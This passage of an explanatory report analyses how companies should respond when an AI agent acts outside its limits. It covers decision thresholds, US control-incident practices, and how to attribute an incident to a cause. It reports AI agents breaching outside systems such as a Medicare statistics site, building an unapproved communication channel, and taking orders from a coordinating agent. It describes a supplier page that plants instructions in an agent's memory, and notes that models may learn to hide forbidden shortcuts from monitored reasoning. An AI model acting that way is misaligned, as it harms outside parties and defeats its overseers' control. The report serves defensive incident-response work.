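Suppose a late report costs the company 1 unit and a compromised agent costs it 50. The threshold for holding the agent is then a 1/51 probability of compromise, or about 2 per cent. After the direct query, that probability was about 3 per cent, so the expected loss is 1.7 units from running the agent and 0.97 from holding it. The company should hold the agent, even though compromise is still the least likely of the four causes.

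Other losses change the answer:

| Situation | *L*_hold | *L*_miss | Threshold | Decision at 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Monday | 1 | 50 | 2.0 per cent | Hold |
| A buyer checks every price before ordering | 1 | 10 | 9.1 per cent | Keep running |
| Contract talks that day depend on the report | 10 | 50 | 16.7 per cent | Keep running |
| The agent's login also opens the payroll system | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 per cent | Hold |

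Once the investigator finds that the agent copied its query from an untrusted page, the probability rises to 66 per cent and the company should hold the agent in all four situations. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so the company doesn't need exact sums. It can ask how many needless holds it would accept to stop one compromised agent. If it would accept 50, the threshold is 1/51.

A partial hold may be better than either choice. Suppose the company revokes only the database login, so that the agent has to use the spreadsheet again. This causes a loss of 0.1 units if the agent is harmless and prevents four-fifths of the damage if it is compromised. At a 3 per cent probability of compromise, the expected loss is about 0.44 units, less than half that of a full hold. Above about 8 per cent, the full hold is better because the remaining fifth of the damage outweighs the loss from a late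 report.

A partial hold requires the company to know what the agent can reach. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may fail to grasp the scope of an incident and suspend far more than necessary if they can't observe why an AI system acted.

The formula also omits harm that no outsider directed, such as the serious damage done by the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The company can include such harm by adding the expected loss from each of the other causes. For example, the probability of drift after the direct query was about 26 per cent. If a drifted agent would cause a loss of 5 units, drift would add 1.3 units to the expected loss from running the agent, about three-quarters as much as compromise adds.

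### The response that fits each cause

If the behaviour is a new capability, the company tests it on fresh tasks and decides whether to keep it. If so, the company gives the agent explicit permission, such as a read-only login for the price tables, and names the database in the system prompt as an approved source. It then measures a new baseline. If the permission is not written down, a later investigator could not tell the approved shortcut from a misuse of the login.

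If the behaviour comes from drift, the company restores the approved notes, prompt or model version and repeats the stored tasks to check that direct queries have returned to their old rate. It also has to fix the cause, because the restored notes may become distorted again if the agent keeps summarising its own summaries. If training caused the drift, the company can return to an earlier model, but only the developer can correct the new one.

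If the agent has been compromised, the company revokes every login the agent could have read, including those it did not use, because an attacker may have copies. It rebuilds the agent from verified files, since a cleaned-up system may still contain a hidden way back in. It also checks past reports for altered prices and looks for other agents that read the same page.

If a fault led to the behaviour, the company repairs the fault and tests the agent again. The tests should include a similar fault, because an agent that looked for a way around one failed export may do so again when another fails.

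An event with several causes needs several of these responses. If a planted instruction worked only because months of notes had made the agent prone to seeking fresh prices, removing the instruction would leave the agent vulnerable to the next one.

### Mistaking one cause for another

The worst mistake may be to approve poisoned memory because it looks like learning. Suppose a supplier's page tells the agent to take prices from the database and to list that supplier first when two offers are close. The agent saves both instructions in its notes. Its reports become more current, so the company grants permanent access to the database and approves the notes, including the instruction to favour the supplier, as part of a new baseline.

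Later tests would then treat the attacker's instruction as normal behaviour. Restoring the baseline after another incident would reinstall the instruction, and copying the useful notes to other agents would spread the attack. Checking who first wrote each saved instruction could prevent this, but only if the company had kept the notes' history.

Other mistakes are less serious but can still leave the problem in place:

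| Actual cause | Treated as | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Drift | The company restores the notes, but the attacker's page and any stolen login still work |
| Drift | Compromise | The company changes every password, and the agent's summaries slowly produce the same habit again |
| New capability | Fault | The company blocks one script, and the agent writes another |
| Fault | New capability | One failed export leads the company to grant permanent database access |

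OpenAI made a similar mistake before the July intrusion. It treated the takeover of its package store only as a security fault, and the agents soon set up another message board.

Approving a behaviour should require stronger evidence than stopping it, because a hold is easier to reverse. If the shortcut is worth 2 units and permanently approving an attack would do 400 units of harm, approval makes sense only when the probability of compromise is below 2/402, or about 0.5 per cent. At 3 per cent, the company should hold the agent and investigate further before approving anything.

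### The US practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued ten practices for handling incidents that arise while developers train or test AI agents. In the title, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order told federal agencies to replace the older term with "super intelligence", or SI.

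The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices are voluntary and meant for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. They may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a "control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

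A control incident originates with the AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident is an attack on a computer system, though one event can be both. An unauthorised payment or an unapproved message to an outsider could count as a control incident even if no hacking was involved.

The ten practices cover five stages:

| Stage | Main steps for the operator |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit access, build ways to stop agents quickly and hold drills. Start or resume work only when senior leaders accept the risk |
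| Detect | Define each agent's limits, monitor the model, harness, machine and network, and place "canaries" that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Respond | Preserve weights, checkpoints, logs and rejected tool calls. Shut down affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke logins |
| Recover | Rebuild from verified files, test the containment and check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
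| Report | Notify affected parties, meet legal duties, share information with the government and inform the public where appropriate |

To address problems that make AI incidents unusual, the agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. The outside investigation of the July intrusion lacked this cross-check, because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts that included Sol's own.

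The agencies also ask developers to recover from training incidents without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, the model might learn to avoid the shortcut, or it might only learn not to mention it.

### Classification and attribution

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. Actions produced by prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model therefore count as instructed and are not control incidents by definition. NIST had already named the injection case "agent hijacking" in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

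An operator therefore has to attribute an action before classifying it. Suppose the purchasing agent's direct query bypassed one of the company's controls and was serious enough to count as significant. The query would be a control incident if it came from drift, but an attack on the agent if it came from hidden text on a supplier's page. The log would look the same in both cases. The most likely classification would change during the investigation as the probability of compromise rose from 3 to 66 and then 95 per cent.

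Separating the two is still useful. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that different causes may require different investigations even when the visible result looks the same. A count of control incidents that included every successful injection would also be a poor measure of how often agents exceed their limits on their own.

Orders from other agents are harder to classify. During the July intrusion, some agents took work from a coordinating agent that had no authority over them. The coordinating agent was not the operator, and "adversary" also fits it poorly because it had the same aim as the others. Since the definition covers "one or more" agents, the simplest reading is that the group's attack was a single control incident, whichever agent gave the orders.

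A more general criticism is that responders rarely know the cause while an incident is under way. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article on the technology site BleepingComputer, sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust. The sponsored article argues that investigators often don't know the agent's intent at that point, but do have an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions, so they should first ask whose login the agent used. BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in that advice, but the July intrusion supports the claim that the cause is hard to know during an incident, because Hugging Face had thousands of recorded events and still reasonably supposed that an outside attacker was behind them.

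Uncertainty about how to classify the behaviour matters less for containment than for reporting. Preserving evidence, stopping the agent and revoking its logins make sense either way. Reporting duties may differ, because the law can require a company to report a cybersecurity incident, while the agencies ask companies to volunteer information specific to control incidents. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. A supplier that classified an intrusion as a problem of model behaviour might wrongly conclude that such a deadline did not apply.

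One solution is to report what the agent did and add the cause later. Eurasia Review proposes a common record of near-misses that covers the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. A company can draft all five parts without knowing why the agent acted.

NIST's planned guidance may face the same difficulty. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a slide deck for the May workshop, described AI as a victim or target in some incidents and as a tool for deception in others. MeriTalk reports that NIST is now considering two parts for its main incident-response guide, SP 800-61. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Responders who don't yet know the cause would need instructions that are the same in both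 parts, or a clear rule for switching between them.

NIST also plans to examine changes to its guidance on logs, including the records needed to trace a model's history. Such changes could make attribution faster, but they would not help a responder in the first hour if the relevant logs belonged to another company.

### Two incidents that outsiders learned of late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website that held Medicare statistics. The agent had no known attacker behind it. OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*.

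We can't tell from the interval alone whether OpenAI was slow to discover the breach or slow to report it. Slow discovery is plausible, since a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days. Either way, unless the people running the Australian website had noticed the breach themselves, they could not check what the agent had read or fix the weakness it had used.

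In another case, OpenAI's agents used a site outside their intended scope, reportedly a wiki, to build a lasting, unapproved communication channel. Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem* claims that OpenAI first classified this as misalignment rather than a security incident, and that it therefore became public only when researchers published their findings. This is a secondhand account in a commentary that argues for tighter access controls, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's reasons.

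If the account is right, OpenAI treated "misalignment" and "security incident" as alternatives, though both can apply to the same behaviour. "Misalignment" describes how the agents pursued their task, and "security incident" describes what they did to a system or its controls. OpenAI should decide whom to notify based on the boundary the agents crossed, and what to repair based on the cause.

### Who judges whether a behaviour is beneficial

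OpenAI has itself remarked that finding shortcuts can be desired behaviour. The purchasing company probably agrees, since an agent that never found a faster method would be less useful. But the people affected by the direct database query could judge it differently:

- The purchasing manager, who uses the report, gets more recent prices.
- The company, which operates the agent, also benefits but now has an agent that takes logins from configuration files.
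- The model's developer may see a habit that is harmless here and dangerous at another customer.
- A supplier whose confidential terms are in the same database gains nothing and may lose a negotiating advantage.

These parties also have authority over different things. The manager can judge whether the report is useful but can't grant access that the company has reserved for others. The company can approve the shortcut within its own systems, and the developer can decide whether to train future models to take such shortcuts. None of them can consent for an outsider. The person who requested the research had no right to authorise a break-in, however useful the Medicare statistics were to them.

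Permission to use a tool also doesn't cover every use of it. Eurasia Review gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place orders. If that agent placed an order at an excellent price, the company would save money but would still have to decide whether it wanted an agent that spends without asking.

The October practices leave the operator's senior leaders to decide whether to start or resume work. They know the system and its purpose, but they also have a reason to undercount losses that fall on others. Suppose a compromised purchasing agent would lose 50 units, 10 of them the company's and 40 its suppliers'. If the company counted only its own losses, its threshold would be about 9 per cent, and it would keep the agent running at a 3 per cent chance of compromise. If it counted all 50 units, the threshold would be 2 per cent, and it should hold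 the agent.

Such losses are common in the cases that developers have disclosed. In TechRadar, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions from four developers between July and October 2026. About half of the actions reached an outside party. The executive criticises the agencies for writing mainly for the organisations that run the agents, when none of the victims was training or testing such an agent at the time.

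The practices give outsiders some protection by calling for independent auditors and for operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if those systems were not its final target. But outsiders who wait for this notice depend on the operator to discover the incident and describe it correctly. TechRadar recommends that companies keep their own logs in the systems where agents act and treat an agent's account of its actions as an unverified claim. With such a log, the Australian website's staff could have judged the harm without waiting for OpenAI.
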